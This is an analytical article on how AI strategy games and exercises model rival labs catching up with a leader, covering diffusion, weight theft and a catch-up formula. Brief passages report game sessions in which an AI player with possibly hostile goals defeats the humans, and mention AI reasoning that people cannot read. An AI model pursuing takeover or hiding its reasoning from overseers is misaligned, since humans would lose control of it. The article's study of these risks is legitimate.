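# How AI strategy games model rivals catching up with the leader

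## What a lead is and what makes it shrink or last

In AI strategy games, players take the roles of laboratories and governments competing to build advanced artificial intelligence, and play through several years of that competition in a few hours. Most are tabletop exercises in which a facilitator presents a scenario, the players decide what their laboratory or government does next, and an umpire determines the result of each move. The umpire may be a person, a panel, a set of written rules or a computer program. This format, including the umpire, comes from military wargaming.

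Intelligence Rising, an AI strategy game, grew out of role-play exercises in Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of it. Four teams play, two as states and two as technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly commits to at most two policy actions, which can be anything the team thinks up. It also divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries make others possible. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using running scores for budget, soft power, hard power and cyber power. A full session lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

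Other exercises include different roles. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the researcher Steven Adler describes a game with a dozen people. The roles included a US President, a chief of staff and the whole AI safety community, which one man played, while Adler played the AI. The Endgame, described in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, has about 40 players, with roles including AI laboratories, venture capitalists and the Chinese government. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants played US agencies and foreign governments in a crisis over Chinese artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

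In all of these, somebody has to turn a player's intention into a result. *Thumb on the scale* describes one way to do this, used in the Long Game Project's engine for running exercises. Each move comes with a stated probability of success, pros and cons, and the effects it would have if it worked, and the umpire rules on it. Suppose the player of a trailing laboratory announces that it will copy the leader's training method. The umpire has to decide whether that works and how much closer it brings the laboratory to the leader. The second decision depends on an assumption about how rivals catch up, even if nobody has written it down.

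### Three measures of a lead

The leader is the player with the most capable AI at a given moment, and a follower is a rival behind it. Which player leads can change during a game.

Three measures describe how far ahead the leader is. The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower on some scale of AI ability, such as a benchmark score. The calendar lag, also called the raw lead, is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped improving. Release dates and test scores give at least a rough estimate of the calendar lag. Catch-up time is harder to estimate because nobody can observe it while the leader keeps improving.

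The two times need not be close. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, put the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan built a model around the same pair of numbers, with a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to draw level. Gan states that these numbers are inputs to a scenario. He fitted the model to them, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence that they are right.

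A six-month lead can take about twelve months to close after the leader stops. Suppose the leader gains one point a month on some scale, and the follower is six points behind and keeping pace. Of the follower's monthly point, 0.2 comes from its own work and 0.8 from the leader, and the leader's contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap. In the first weeks after the leader stops, the follower still gains almost a full point a month. It slows to 0.6 points a month when the gap is three points, and to 0.33 when the gap is one point. It closes the first half of the gap in under four months and needs more than eight for the second half.

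When progress changes speed, the same lag in months can also mean a different gap in capability. Gan's scale runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, his leader takes 18 months to cross the scale and covers the second half in roughly the last three. A follower six months behind is about 6 percent of the scale behind at the start, but a follower three months behind near the finish would be about half the scale behind. Players who see "three months behind" on a status card therefore can't tell much about the capability gap unless they know how fast the leader is moving.

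### Own research and diffusion

The calculation above splits the follower's progress into own research and diffusion. Own research is what the follower's staff would achieve without the leader, using their own chips, data and ideas. Diffusion is capability passing from the leader to the follower by any route, whether or not the leader is willing. The diffusion share is the fraction of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. It is 80 percent in the small calculation and 81 percent at the start of Gan's fuller one. The 81 percent is the value that makes a six-month lag consistent with a twelve-month catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

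Followers that are the same number of months behind can pose very different threats, depending on how much compute (chips, data centres and electricity) they have. In Gan's main case, a follower six months behind does its own research at about an eighth of the leader's pace at equal capability, so it takes twelve months to catch up. With as much compute as the leader, the same follower catches up in 4.4 months.

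The split between a follower's own research and diffusion from the leader also affects what players can do about a lead. Export controls on chips are meant to slow the follower's own research. Better security against theft reduces diffusion without affecting that research. If the leader pauses, the follower has nothing new to copy, so its progress slows but does not stop.

In practice, independent discovery is hard to tell from copying from the outside, because two laboratories can reach the same idea separately after reading the same earlier papers. Ideas also travel from Chinese laboratories to American ones. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), recounts that Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer the techniques behind R1 after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the model. A game in which capability flows only from the leader to its rivals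 leaves out the flow in the other direction.

### The routes of diffusion

Capability passes from leader to follower by six main routes:

- Open-weight release: the leader publishes a model's trained parameters, and anyone can download and run the model.
- Publication: the leader explains a method in public, as Google did in 2017 with the transformer, the architecture on which OpenAI then built.
- Movement of staff: researchers change employer and take their know-how with them.
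- Distillation: the follower trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- Theft: spies or hackers take parameters, code or research plans.
- Copying a proven result: the leader has shown that something works, so the follower can spend its effort on a confirmed target, which lowers the cost of getting there.

A fast follower is a rival that deliberately leaves the expensive failures to the leader, then saves money and time by copying what the leader has shown to work. Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without saying much about its methods, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Researchers had long speculated about the idea, so DeepSeek's speed may have come partly from its own earlier work. This makes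 the case more useful as an illustration of fast following than as a measure of how much time copying saves.

Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on computer chips. They attribute these lasting leads to industrial capacity, huge capital investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can fully write down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, paid access to models and the poaching of researchers. That contrast is fair for algorithms but weaker for the hardware AI runs on. In an economic model of competition over AGI, the research organisation RAND tracks separate gaps between leader and follower in technology quality, deployment intensity and hardware capacity. A follower could match the leader's best model but lack the chips to run it widely,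 and a game that gives each player a single capability score cannot represent that position.

### Why a designer cannot avoid the choice

Leaving out a rule for catching up is also a design choice. The table shows what happens under three possible rules in the earlier setting, where the leader gains one point a month and the follower is six points behind.

| How the follower advances | Gap after a year if the leader keeps going | Time to draw level if the leader stops |
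|---|---|---|
| Own research only, 0.2 points a month | 15.6 points | 30 months |
| Own research only, 1 point a month | 6 points | 6 months |
| Own research of 0.2 points a month, plus diffusion that starts at 0.8 and shrinks with the gap | 6 points | about 12 months |

Without diffusion, a leader that maintains its speed never loses its lead to a follower that is no faster, and a slower follower falls further behind every month. Leaving diffusion out can also make a lead look too fragile. Someone who sees the follower keeping pace and attributes this entirely to the follower's own research will conclude that the leader can stop for only six months before losing its lead. If most of the follower's pace comes from diffusion, the leader can stop for about twelve months.

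A nine-month pause to work on safety would affect the leading laboratory's lead differently under each rule. Under the first rule, its players would remain more than four points ahead. If the follower gains a full point a month unaided, they would lose the lead at month six. With diffusion, they would end the pause less than a point ahead. Players who are equally cautious in all three games may therefore choose differently, and an observer could easily mistake the effect of the rule for a finding about human nature.

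The rule for how a lead shrinks or lasts also affects whether players should race, which means giving up safety effort or caution to advance faster than a rival. Racing works best where a lead, once won, lasts. Where diffusion is strong, the follower can end up with what the leader raced to build. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies cannot currently keep out state-backed spies, so China might get superhuman AI right after the companies built it. It suggests that moving more slowly while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead at that level. Players on the following side can wait if copying easily brings them most of the way. If they think the lead is about to become permanent, they have a reason to steal or even attack. Axios reports that in Intelligence Rising, states that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action before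 the leader can deploy its most powerful systems.

Some games leave the speed at which rivals catch up to the scenario or the umpire instead of fixing it in the written rules. In the AI 2027 exercise that Adler played, AI abilities rose at the pace of a published forecast, with each half-hour round standing for a few months, so much of the assumption about catching up came from the scenario. AI 2027 has one dominant American company, while the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives that company two rivals only one month behind, because the field looked more crowded at the start of 2026. In a loosely structured game, the umpire may never write the assumption down and may change it from one ruling to the next. According to *Thumb on the scale* (2026), the Long Game Project's engine at least logs every ruling with its reasoning, so a reader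 can check afterwards how much a successful copy or theft helped a rival.

Players act on how large they believe the lead is. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants had to judge whether the technical claims implied by the timeline of a Chinese crash programme were true, and whether to believe an American company that wanted government support. A game that shows every player's exact score removes this uncertainty and some of the pressure to race out of fear.

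### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Rulebooks are good evidence of what designers believed about catching up. Records of play add how people behaved under rules based on those beliefs, but they don't show how fast real laboratories catch up, because the rules or the umpire set the speed. The records also rely on the memories of people with a stake in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on a structured elicitation from three senior facilitators, and several of the paper's authors helped to build the game.

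Formal models show exactly what follows from an assumption. Gan can calculate how long a halted leader stays ahead at a given rate of diffusion, but the calculation doesn't show whether diffusion works that way. Experiments with human players can observe behaviour instead of assuming it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous pairs act as rival companies and choose between safe and unsafe development over a series of rounds, and whoever has taken the most development steps at the end wins. This design can isolate how being behind changes a person's choices, but the players are not running laboratories, and the experimenters set the length of each step.

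Measurements of real gaps come closest to the catch-up time that games need. Benchmark scores and release dates can show how far a follower's public models trail the leader's, but they miss whatever laboratories keep private. They also give a calendar lag, which may be half or double the catch-up time. Individual cases such as o1 and R1 show that a route to catching up has worked at least once, but they are a skewed sample because successful theft often stays secret and failed attempts to copy seldom make the news.

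Forecasts based on argument are the only evidence about situations without precedent, such as AI doing most AI research. How much weight they deserve depends on the reasoning and on who is making them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, has argued that America and its allies hold a strong position in AI and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company stands to gain if governments agree, which is a reason to look closely at how long it expects the lead to last, though it doesn't make the company wrong.

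## Catch-up rules in existing games and exercises, and what play has shown

### Catch-up devices in general strategy games

General strategy games had to deal with runaway leaders long before there were games about AI. A player who gets ahead in technology early can use it to build a stronger economy and research faster still, and the others then usually have little chance of winning. Freeciv, a free computer game modelled on *Civilization*, has an optional rule called technology leakage, which reduces the research needed for a technology as more of the other civilisations learn it. Under one setting, the rule counts only civilisations where the player has an embassy.

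Suppose a technology takes 100 points to research, there are four other civilisations, and the largest possible reduction is 50 percent. A player needs 87.5 points if one of the four already has the technology and 50 if all of them do. The leader, who researches it first, needs the full 100. Leakage therefore helps the players at the back most. The runner-up gets the smallest reduction because only the leader is ahead of it, so the rule narrows the gaps among the other players more than it threatens the leader.

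Hearts of Iron IV, a game about the Second World War, keeps leads short by slowing the leader. Each technology has a year, and a country that starts researching it before that year takes longer to finish. This shortens leads even if the followers learn nothing from the leader. The closest equivalent in AI would be a training method that can't be used until the next generation of chips arrives.

Freeciv players can also trade technologies by treaty or send diplomats to steal them. Either way, the player gains a whole technology at once, so the gap narrows in a jump. But trading can also widen a lead, since two advanced players who swap technologies get further ahead of everyone else.

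### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising relies on players' decisions and the facilitator's rulings rather than a discount like Freeciv's. In the version Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, the technology tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top level is radically transformative AI, their term for AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. How fast a team advances depends on its research capacity, a single score that combines researchers, data and compute.

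Each turn, a team decides whether to research in public or in secret. Once a basic breakthrough is public, the other teams can put their own capacity into building on it. If the research is secret, rivals can't read the result, but they can still steal it. The facilitator can also introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery, which shrinks a lead even if no player chose to share.

Theft is mainly a contest of cyber power, which teams build up over the game. In one typical move, the Chinese government breaks into Alphabet, watches its research and takes some of the results. In another, the US government and Microsoft target a secret Tencent project. Governments also bribe employees of rival companies. Defenders can pool their cyber power, but dice still decide the outcome, and an attack can succeed even when the two sides are equally strong. The published description only outlines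 the rules and has no formula for how far a successful theft moves the thief along the tree, so the facilitator decides. The game materials belong to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity.

Some of the rules favour whoever is already ahead. Companies prioritise research that raises their own research capacity, so an early advantage can compound. Top researchers also prefer to join the laboratory making the most exciting advances. This assumption dates from 2019, when DeepMind had an unusual concentration of talent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that the rise of OpenAI, Anthropic and others has since made a pure winner-takes-all model less convincing. Players still responded to this rule by putting a lot of effort into recruitment. Alphabet teams opened research hubs in Europe and Africa, and Tencent teams recruited through the company's video games.

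Even so, leads often didn't last. Theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters) or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across the games. Late in play, one bloc frequently led in research while the other led in cyber power and could steal the research leader's work. Some teams found out near the end that their whole effort might have been wasted because they had neglected security. Often more than one team reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for the safety of its system, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending for every player.

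A follower can also narrow the gap by attacking the leader, as runners-up did in quite a few games. In about a third of the more recent games, compute was the main factor in China's moves against Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized the island's chip factories. The seizures set American companies back significantly but did not stop AI progress altogether. They sometimes gave China more compute if it could restart production.

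The length of a turn probably explains some of the ties. American presidential elections take place every two turns, so each turn covers two years. Two teams that finish on the same turn tie, even if one would have finished 18 months earlier. *How to pace the US frontier* estimates an American lead of four to eight months, which is at most a third of a turn, so the game can hardly represent it except through the facilitator's judgement. Players who know it is the last turn also have less reason to fear retaliation for a theft.

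These observations come from three facilitators, who had each run between 15 and 20 of the 43 games, sometimes together. After 17 of the games, they had filled in a form with a narrative of the main events and a ranking of themes such as espionage and competition for talent. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators wrote down their answers to the research questions separately, then sorted them into clusters in a session Saeri led. Writing separately keeps one confident colleague from steering the other two, but it can't do much about the years they had already spent exchanging lessons, or about their having made many of the rulings they were remembering.

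There was also no control group that played the same starting position without theft or with six-month turns, so the effect of hacking can't be separated from that of published research or the facilitator's generosity. Frequencies are mostly given in words such as "often" and "quite a few". Players were far from a random sample. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, and groups that expect theft to matter may well steal more.

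No team that was ready to deploy radically transformative AI chose to wait because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This result looks more reliable than the others, because a single exception would have refuted it and a facilitator would probably remember one. The teams that did slow down paused earlier, before anyone had reached radically transformative AI, and usually had better endings.

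The game leaves out some important followers. Players take the roles of large companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, while start-ups appear only as external shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups have led much of the real innovation, and that firms promoting open models, such as Mistral and Meta, are difficult to represent. A company that gives everyone a strong model would narrow several gaps at once, but no regular player in the game has that role.

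### AI 2027 and the exercise built around it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a written scenario, but it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and describes catching up more specifically than most games do. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the other companies by three to nine months. By mid-2026, China's best laboratory, DeepCent, trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. China has roughly 12 percent of the world's AI compute, made up of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best.

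The Chinese government responds by merging its laboratories into a collective around DeepCent. The collective uses nearly half of China's AI compute, or about 6 percent of the world total, and its main site receives more than 80 percent of new Chinese chips. The merger creates no new chips, but the researchers now share algorithms and data. Many games have no rule that lets followers catch up by combining. In Intelligence Rising, the same effect arises informally, because players on the Chinese government and Chinese company teams tend to sit at one table and plan together without being told to.

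American rivals, meanwhile, catch up with OpenBrain's public models but stay behind the ones it uses internally. Several competitors match its public model, Agent-0, by early 2026, one of them with an open-weight model. OpenBrain then releases Agent-1, which it has already been using to speed up its own research. Just before that release, a player who judged the lead by the products on the market would think it had almost gone. To model this, a game would need to keep a public and a private score for each laboratory and let the leader decide when to reveal its private one.

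China's spies in the story steal algorithmic secrets all the time. Stealing a model's weights is a bigger operation, because they fill several terabytes on a secure server. The spies expect to manage it perhaps once before OpenBrain notices and tightens its security. Agent-1's weights could raise China's research speed by nearly 50 percent. Waiting for a better model would bring a larger gain, but by then OpenBrain's security might be too strong to breach. The theft happens in February 2027. The follower has to choose when to use its one good chance, which is a much more interesting decision for a player than a theft attempt that can be repeated every turn.

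A successful theft gives the follower the leader's model as it stood that day, but not the leader's rate of progress. OpenBrain trains Agent-2, its model of early 2027, almost continuously and updates the weights every day, so a stolen copy would start to go out of date immediately. China would also still have far less compute for running copies and experiments. Without further thefts, the gap should therefore widen again, though more slowly than before because the stolen model helps with research. An umpire makes theft too powerful by declaring the two sides level from then on, and too weak by treating the stolen model as a single step up the technology tree with no effect on later research.

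The lags are the authors' best guesses. They consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than what follows, and think the developments of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower. Their later scenario puts two American rivals only one month behind, which shows how quickly such an assumption can change. The exercises cannot independently confirm the scenario, because exercises helped shape it and Adler's session took its pace from the forecast.

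Another session, "Optimal China", began about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. The Chinese leadership was unusually capable and feared both human extinction and American dominance. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life. China could put its resources into safety and into closing the compute gap, but it had nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and unwilling to stop. The AIs won easily. In an earlier session with a cautious, competent American government, the United States led an international pause and the humans won easily. China accepted the pause after failing to interest even trading partners such as Brazil in a counterproposal.

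These two sessions can't show that cautious leaders succeed and cautious followers fail, because their premises differed and, in "Optimal China", the player of the AI also drew its goals from a set that ranged from friendly to hostile. But the starting date clearly mattered. *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China needs about a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If that is right, a Chinese team with nine months to play cannot catch up by ordinary means even if the leader stops at the start, so it has to steal, bargain or attack. One of the organisers thought afterwards that China should have pushed harder for a deal early.

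Compute changed hands or disappeared faster than knowledge did. OpenAI's AIs made up about 20 percent of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups together held around 90 percent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. During one phase, the best model was not available to the public, and a single AI with nearly half the world's compute was far ahead of the rest. In another phase, the public could use frontier models. This gave ordinary users AI of the same quality but far less of it, and barely affected the outcome. Conventional missiles then destroyed much of the world's data centre capacity. A month of chip production in Taiwan became a much larger share of what remained, so control of new chips became more important relative to existing stockpiles.

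The players' accounts contain no written diffusion rule, so it is hard to tell whether China lost in "Optimal China" because its position was hopeless or because nobody tried the moves the umpire would have rewarded.

Exercises for government officials often set the rival's progress in advance. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* and RAND's *Infinite Potential*, the briefing included a Chinese advance that players had to respond to. An exercise can study those responses without any rule for how quickly the rival closed the gap. But because the rival's progress is fixed, it shows less about whether the leader could safely have slowed down a year earlier.

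### Plan A: letting others catch up on purpose

In the games so far, the leader mostly loses its lead unwillingly. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes that the United States give away much of its lead. In its main scenario, Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's methods include slowing research, increasing transparency, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

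Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the earlier scenario and some of this one, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move the chips into data centres that auditors from both sides can inspect. They then cap how capable AI may become and raise the cap at the same time and the same rate. The models are available to everyone in the world. In the mid-2030s, development stops for some years at about the level of the best human minds, while AIs at that level work on making their successors safe.

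In *AI 2040*, followers catch up with the leader mainly through what the plan calls total research transparency. Laboratories publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but model weights and much of the training data stay inside the data centres. Outsiders can buy compute there and run experiments on unfinished models. When a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job, companies and non-profits around the world quickly notice.

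The plan considers stricter arrangements and gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each. With total transparency, about 67 percent would leak. The figure is below 100 partly because some progress consists of large datasets that never leave the building. If researchers worked inside a guarded site but could go home, and only edited reports came out, the estimate is about 47 percent. If they had to stay inside and could not communicate with anyone outside, it is still 14 percent. The guesses do not come from security experts, as the plan acknowledges, but they are the nearest thing in any of these scenarios to an explicit diffusion rule. A designer could use the three numbers in a game as settings for players to choose between.

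The main reason for a leader to choose the leakiest setting is that governments would make better decisions if independent researchers could examine the evidence on safety. Openness also weakens one incentive to race. A company that expects to keep a discovery for itself has a reason to pursue it even if it makes AI harder to supervise. The plan gives the example of AI that reasons in a form people can't read. If rivals could see any serious work in that direction and would immediately share the benefits, the company would end up with AI that is harder to supervise and no lead. Spreading the technology also makes it harder for one company or government to dominate everyone else. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, put transparency second among the plan's principles, after buying time.

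It also gives China a reason to sign. Alexander points out that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Friedman objects to such a tie in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. China would get access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the front. He argues that these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. On this view, inspections can show whether each side is keeping its promises but don't settle who should be ahead.

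Readers of the plan also worried that if the agreement failed after a pause close to superintelligence, with everyone equally advanced, dozens of laboratories might be able to build it, where previously only one or two could. One reader asked why a secret Chinese project would need more than ten years to do what open racing would have finished in about one year.

The plan relies on limited compute to slow a secret project. It assumes the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029 and devotes around half of them to AI research. The project would therefore have one two-hundredth of the research compute, and a single company with a fifth of that compute would have 40 times as much as the project. One year's work would take the project ten years if it ran at a tenth of the normal speed, so the estimate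 leaves considerable room for leaked algorithms to help. The plan also aims to have fewer new algorithms to leak, by getting most progress from larger training runs. It predicts that lie detectors and better monitoring technology will make it possible by 2040 to be very confident that no secret project exists.

This is a reasonable answer about cheating if the inspectors find nearly all the chips. Alexander gives the expected figure as 98.5 percent. It is a much weaker answer to one government leaving the deal. Alexander considers a collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly, and mentions that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If the deal collapsed in, say, 2034, the United States would have no lead in methods, though it might still have more chips. How much it had given up would depend on what the original lead was worth. Losing a few months' advantage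 is a small sacrifice for a long pause, unless those months would have decided who controlled superintelligence.

Other critics think the plan shares too much for a different reason. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open publication has driven most progress in AI, so governments should restrict the exchange of ideas between researchers, with criminal penalties. Otherwise, the reader argued, someone might discover and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The authors replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. They were open to stricter rules if there was political will and they could find ways to limit that harm. Another participant pointed out that a breakthrough would still be dangerous if only the US and Chinese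 governments knew about it, since each could use it in secret.

If the world relies on larger training runs, adding chips while holding back new algorithms, a sudden algorithmic discovery will have far more hardware to run on. A follower who made such a discovery, or read about it, could advance much faster than Plan A's normal pace. A game based on the plan would need a rule for this event, because a steady percentage of leakage cannot produce a jump like that.

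The session in which a cautious American government led a pause resembled Plan A and ended well. That outcome doesn't resolve Friedman's doubt that a government would agree to the deal, because the scenario assumed a willing one. Alexander is open about making the same assumption in the written plan, where America makes only good choices and other countries respond according to their interests. Testing Friedman's objection would require a session in which the American players had to answer to a Congress, companies and voters, and could refuse to share.

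### The catch-up rules compared

The lags in this table come from each game's rules and premises.

| Game or scenario | How followers catch up | Implied lag | Routes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | With leakage switched on, a technology gets cheaper as others learn it | No fixed lag; players at the back get the most help | Leakage, trade, theft |
| Hearts of Iron IV | Research ahead of its year takes longer, which slows the leader | No fixed lag; large leads are expensive | Mainly own research |
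| Intelligence Rising | Published breakthroughs open the next step to all; the facilitator rules on theft | Leads shorter than a two-year turn are hard to represent | Publication, independent discovery, recruitment, theft, joint projects |
| *AI 2027* | The story fixes each rival's progress | 3 to 9 months for other companies; about 6 months for China in mid-2026 | Own research, pooling between laboratories, open-weight release, theft of secrets and weights |
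| Exercise built around that scenario | The timeline sets the pace; umpire and players settle the rest | No lag in the players' accounts; about nine months to superintelligence at the start of one session | Public access to models, deals and attacks on data centres in the session described |
| *Responding to the Unknown* and *Infinite Potential* | The briefing supplies the rival's progress | Set by the briefing | Largely settled before play |
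| Plan A | Research is public, and both countries raise the capability ceiling together | Near zero for published methods; more than ten years for a secret project to reach superintelligence | Publication and shared access; weights stay locked |

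## A formula for catch-up and what it implies

Freeciv's discount is the only formula in these games for how fast a follower catches up. A designer who wants players to plan around catch-up has to write a rule. The follower could copy the leader after a fixed delay, close a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, or receive a single transfer, such as stolen weights.

### A delay, a share or a single transfer

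Under a fixed delay of six months, the follower's score always equals the leader's score from six months earlier. An umpire can apply this rule using a list of the leader's past scores. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, describes the real race similarly. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months since early 2025, and the institute attributes this steady gap to a copying cycle about as long. But if the leader stops under this rule, the follower catches up six months later and then stops too, because it has nothing left to copy. It would not overtake the leader even if the leader paused for ten years.

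A single transfer raises the follower's level at once and adds nothing afterwards, so it suits the theft of a finished model better than the theft of ideas. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the group's AI 2027 scenario, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028 despite its thefts. It describes secrets as leaking constantly in both directions. Laboratories learn about a rival's model by talking to it and reading its documentation, and they hire and question the rival's researchers. A game needs a continuous rule for that kind of leakage, even if it treats stolen weights as a single event.

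One such rule, closing a fixed share of the gap, also appears in economics. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a country that imports AI as approaching the world's technological frontier at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. The equation has no term for the country's own research, so if the frontier stands still, the country gets ever closer but never reaches it. Gan adds the follower's own research, which lets the follower catch up fully and then overtake the leader.

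### Deriving the catch-up time

Call the capability gap G. Each month the leader adds v points to it, the follower's own research removes a points, and diffusion removes a share d of whatever gap remains. Together:

monthly change in G = v − a − dG

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at a resting level of (v − a)/d. Suppose the gap starts above that level. Diffusion then removes more than the leader adds after own research, so the gap shrinks, and it shrinks more slowly as it nears the resting level. A gap that starts below the level grows towards it. The distance from the resting level always decays at the rate d, so after t months:

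G = resting level + (starting gap − resting level) × e^(−dt)

If the leader halts, v is zero and the resting level becomes −a/d. A negative gap would put the follower in front, so the gap must pass through zero on its way there. Setting G to zero and solving for t gives:

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

Here G is the gap at the moment of the halt and ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction dG/a is the follower's speed from diffusion at that moment divided by its speed from its own work. If diffusion supplied very little of the follower's speed, the catch-up time is close to the calendar lag. The more diffusion supplied, the longer the catch-up time is relative to the lag, because the follower loses more of its speed as the gap closes.

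If the leader slows but doesn't stop, v is still positive. If v is at least as large as a, the resting level is zero or higher and the follower never overtakes. If v is smaller than a, the resting level is negative and the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader finishes the race first. Once the follower is ahead, diffusion stops and the follower advances only through its own research.

### Same lead, different futures

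In the earlier setting, the leader moves at speed 1 and the follower keeps pace, 6 points behind. The follower can gain its one point a month from many mixtures of its own research and diffusion. The table shows three of these mixtures, with a fixed delay for comparison.

| Source of the follower's progress | Own research, points a month | Share of the gap closed monthly | If the leader halts | If the leader drops to half speed |
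|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% diffusion | 0.8 | 3.3% | Follower level after 6.7 months | Follower overtakes after about 15 months |
| 50% diffusion | 0.5 | 8.3% | Follower level after 8.3 months | Gap shrinks towards zero |
| 80% diffusion | 0.2 | 13.3% | Follower level after 12.1 months | Gap settles at 2.25 points |
| Copying after six months | None | Does not apply | Follower level after 6 months, then a permanent tie | Gap settles at 3 points |

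While the leader keeps moving at full speed, players in all four games would see a gap of 6 points and a lag of six months. The games differ only once the leader changes speed. The steady lag that the America First Policy Institute cites therefore doesn't prove that a fixed copying cycle produces it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers another explanation, as a weak guess, that the gap in capability has not changed much because the ratio between American and Chinese compute has not changed much.

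The half-speed column bears on a current policy argument. *America First*, a newsletter commentary, points out a tension between the common claims that China would overtake a slower America and that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If the second claim is true, it suggests, the United States might slow the whole world down by slowing itself. In the formula, this works at 80 percent diffusion, where the follower slows along with the leader and stays behind. At 20 percent, the follower passes the leader in a little over a year. The commentary calls for measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models, which is the number needed to tell which row applies.

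Even in the favourable 80 percent row, a year at half speed cuts the leader's catch-up time from 12.1 months to about 8.3, and it eventually falls to 6.9. The leader is still ahead, but it can't later stop completely for as long without being caught. In a game, a player who has slowed for several turns should therefore have less time available for a full pause.

The share rule also limits how far behind a follower can fall. When the leader moves at a steady speed, the lag settles at (v − a)/(dv) months, which is always less than 1/d. In the 80 percent case 1/d is 7.5 months, so no steady leader can get more than 7.5 months ahead, however fast it moves, although its lead in points can be very large. A game in which leads can grow to several years needs a lower d, or one that falls during play.

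The same formula gives sensible results for what happens after a follower steals the leader's weights. Suppose the theft closes the whole 6-point gap overnight and the leader continues at full speed. In the 80 percent case, the gap is back to 2 points after three months, 3.3 after six and 4.8 after a year. In the 20 percent case, it takes a year to reach 2 points. Theft therefore helps a follower for longer if it does good research of its own, while a follower that relies mainly on diffusion soon needs to steal again. If the stolen model also speeds up the follower's own research by 50 percent, close to what Agent-1's weights could have done for China in AI 2027, the gap in the 80 percent case settles at 5.25 points instead of 6.

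### Using the rule in turns

Most games move in turns, and carelessly converting a monthly rate to a per-turn rate will give the wrong answer. The following example shows the 80 percent case with three-month turns and a leader that has stopped advancing.

| End of turn | Month | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 12 | About 0 |

Tripling the monthly rates to get a three-month turn overstates how fast the follower catches up, because it applies diffusion to the gap at the start of the turn, although the gap shrinks during those three months. Each turn would close 40 percent of the gap, and own research would remove another 0.6 points. The gap would then be 3.0, 1.2 and 0.1 points after successive turns, leaving the follower practically level at month nine. With two-year turns, as in Intelligence Rising, the same method would close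 320 percent of the gap in a single turn.

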